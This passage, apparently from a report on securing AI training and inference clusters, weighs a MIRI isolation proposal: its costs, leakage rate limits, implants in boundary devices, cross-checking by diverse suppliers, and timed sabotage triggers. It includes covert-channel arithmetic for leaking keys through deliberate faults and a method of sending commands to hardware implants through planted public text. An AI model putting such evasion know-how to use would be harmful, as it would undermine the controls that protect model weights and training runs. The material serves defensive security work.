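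MIRI estimates that the parts cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in 72-chip racks, the total is $6 million to $26 million. The range is wide because power filters are mostly made to order by hand, and nobody knows what they would cost in volume. The estimate excludes guards and destructive inspections. At $4 million a rack, taking apart ten racks would cost $40 million, more than the parts for the whole cluster. Even if inspectors caught all tampering in the racks they took apart, checking ten would give 95% confidence of finding tampering only if at least 26% of the cluster's racks had been tampered with.

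Isolating a training cluster may cost more. A self-contained inference group needs a handful of devices to convert the light at its boundary, but a group that takes part in pre-training needs hundreds, which MIRI estimates would cost a single-digit percentage of what the servers cost. The claim that the whole system adds less than 1% to the cost of the cluster is therefore more credible for inference than for training.

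Two other assumptions fit a treaty better than a lab. MIRI assumes a cheating state loses if inspectors catch it even once, because the other side then knows it broke the agreement. A spy whose implant is found loses that implant, but the state behind it can deny involvement and try again. MIRI also accepts a leak of a few kbit/s because a leak that small is useless for secret training runs. At 5 kbit/s, 2 TB of weights would take about a century to leak, so the limit also protects weights, but it offers almost no protection for keys.

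The limit applies to each enclosure, too. A 100,000-accelerator cluster would have 174 enclosures, and if each leaked 5 kbit/s, an attacker could collect 2 TB in about seven months. The attacker would need an altered part in every enclosure, which would give inspectors 174 chances to find one.

A lab has some advantages over MIRI's inspectors, since it owns the building and can move racks, replace cables and open any server. It would still have to check that jamming is legal. It should also treat the jammers as sensitive equipment, because someone who alters one gains a powerful transmitter whose signal everyone expects.

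The proposal came out of a three-week research sprint, and MIRI wants a prototype built and attacked before anyone relies on it. A lab could run a small version of this test by filling one enclosure with servers that hold dummy weights and asking a skilled team to extract the weights. The NIST control on preventing data theft calls for such tests, and the SL5 draft lets each lab decide how often to run them.

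### An implant in the boundary device

All these measures depend on the equipment at the boundary. An altered rate limiter could ignore the cap, and an altered gateway could pass commands to an implant inside. Boundary devices are attractive targets because they are few and all traffic passes through them, so an attacker doesn't need luck to reach the right machine. The draft requires different suppliers for the encryptors but not for the devices that enforce the cap.

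A lab could extend this defense cheaply by putting two rate limiters from different suppliers in series. The stricter one would set the speed, so an attacker would have to defeat both. The lab could also add a separate counter on the cable to check the amount of data that left against the amount its software was supposed to send.

To check the content as well, Cankaya suggests having devices from different supply chains process the same data and releasing the result only if they agree. An optical splitter can send a copy of all outgoing data to another device, which recomputes it. This avoids having to prove that any one chip is clean, which Cankaya considers extremely hard. He says nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and failed with anything beyond very simple chips.

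An altered device can still leak a little information by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya counts each such fault as one bit and proposes a limit on how many to tolerate before investigating. At one bit per fault and ten faults a year, a 256-bit key would take about 26 years to leak. But if the attacker can see which message failed, choosing which one of a million messages fails conveys about 20 bits, and 13 faults would be enough to leak the key. The lab should therefore keep outsiders from seeing individual failures, for example by sending results in batches at fixed times.

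Cross-checking works only when there is a single correct output. Two encryptors or two message filters can follow exactly the same rules, but a second device can't check a model's answer without running the model again. The lab should therefore give boundary devices very simple jobs and inspect every one of them, though inspecting every accelerator would be impractical.

### Sabotage on a timer

Isolation does much less against sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to get any data out. A date, an operation count or a pattern in the data can trigger an implant to start causing errors. Recomputing a secret sample of the training steps is a better defence against such an implant than any shielding.

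Isolation still makes sabotage harder. An attacker who can't send the implant new commands has to choose its trigger before the hardware is delivered. That is perhaps a year before the training run they want to sabotage, and they won't know when the run will start or which machines it will use.

Incoming data is the best remaining way to send an implant a command. AI developers train on large amounts of public text, and anyone can publish a page that contains a chosen pattern. Under the SL5 draft, outside data stays in a separate area until screening clears it, but the screening looks for content meant to mislead an AI model, such as poisoned training examples. A few unusual characters meant as a command to a chip would probably look harmless.

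A simple precaution is to encrypt all imported data with the lab's own key before it enters the cluster. An implant in a network card or storage controller would then receive only random-looking bytes, in which an outsider couldn't plant a recognisable pattern. An implant in the accelerators or host processors that decrypt the data could still detect the pattern, so encryption protects only against implants elsewhere.
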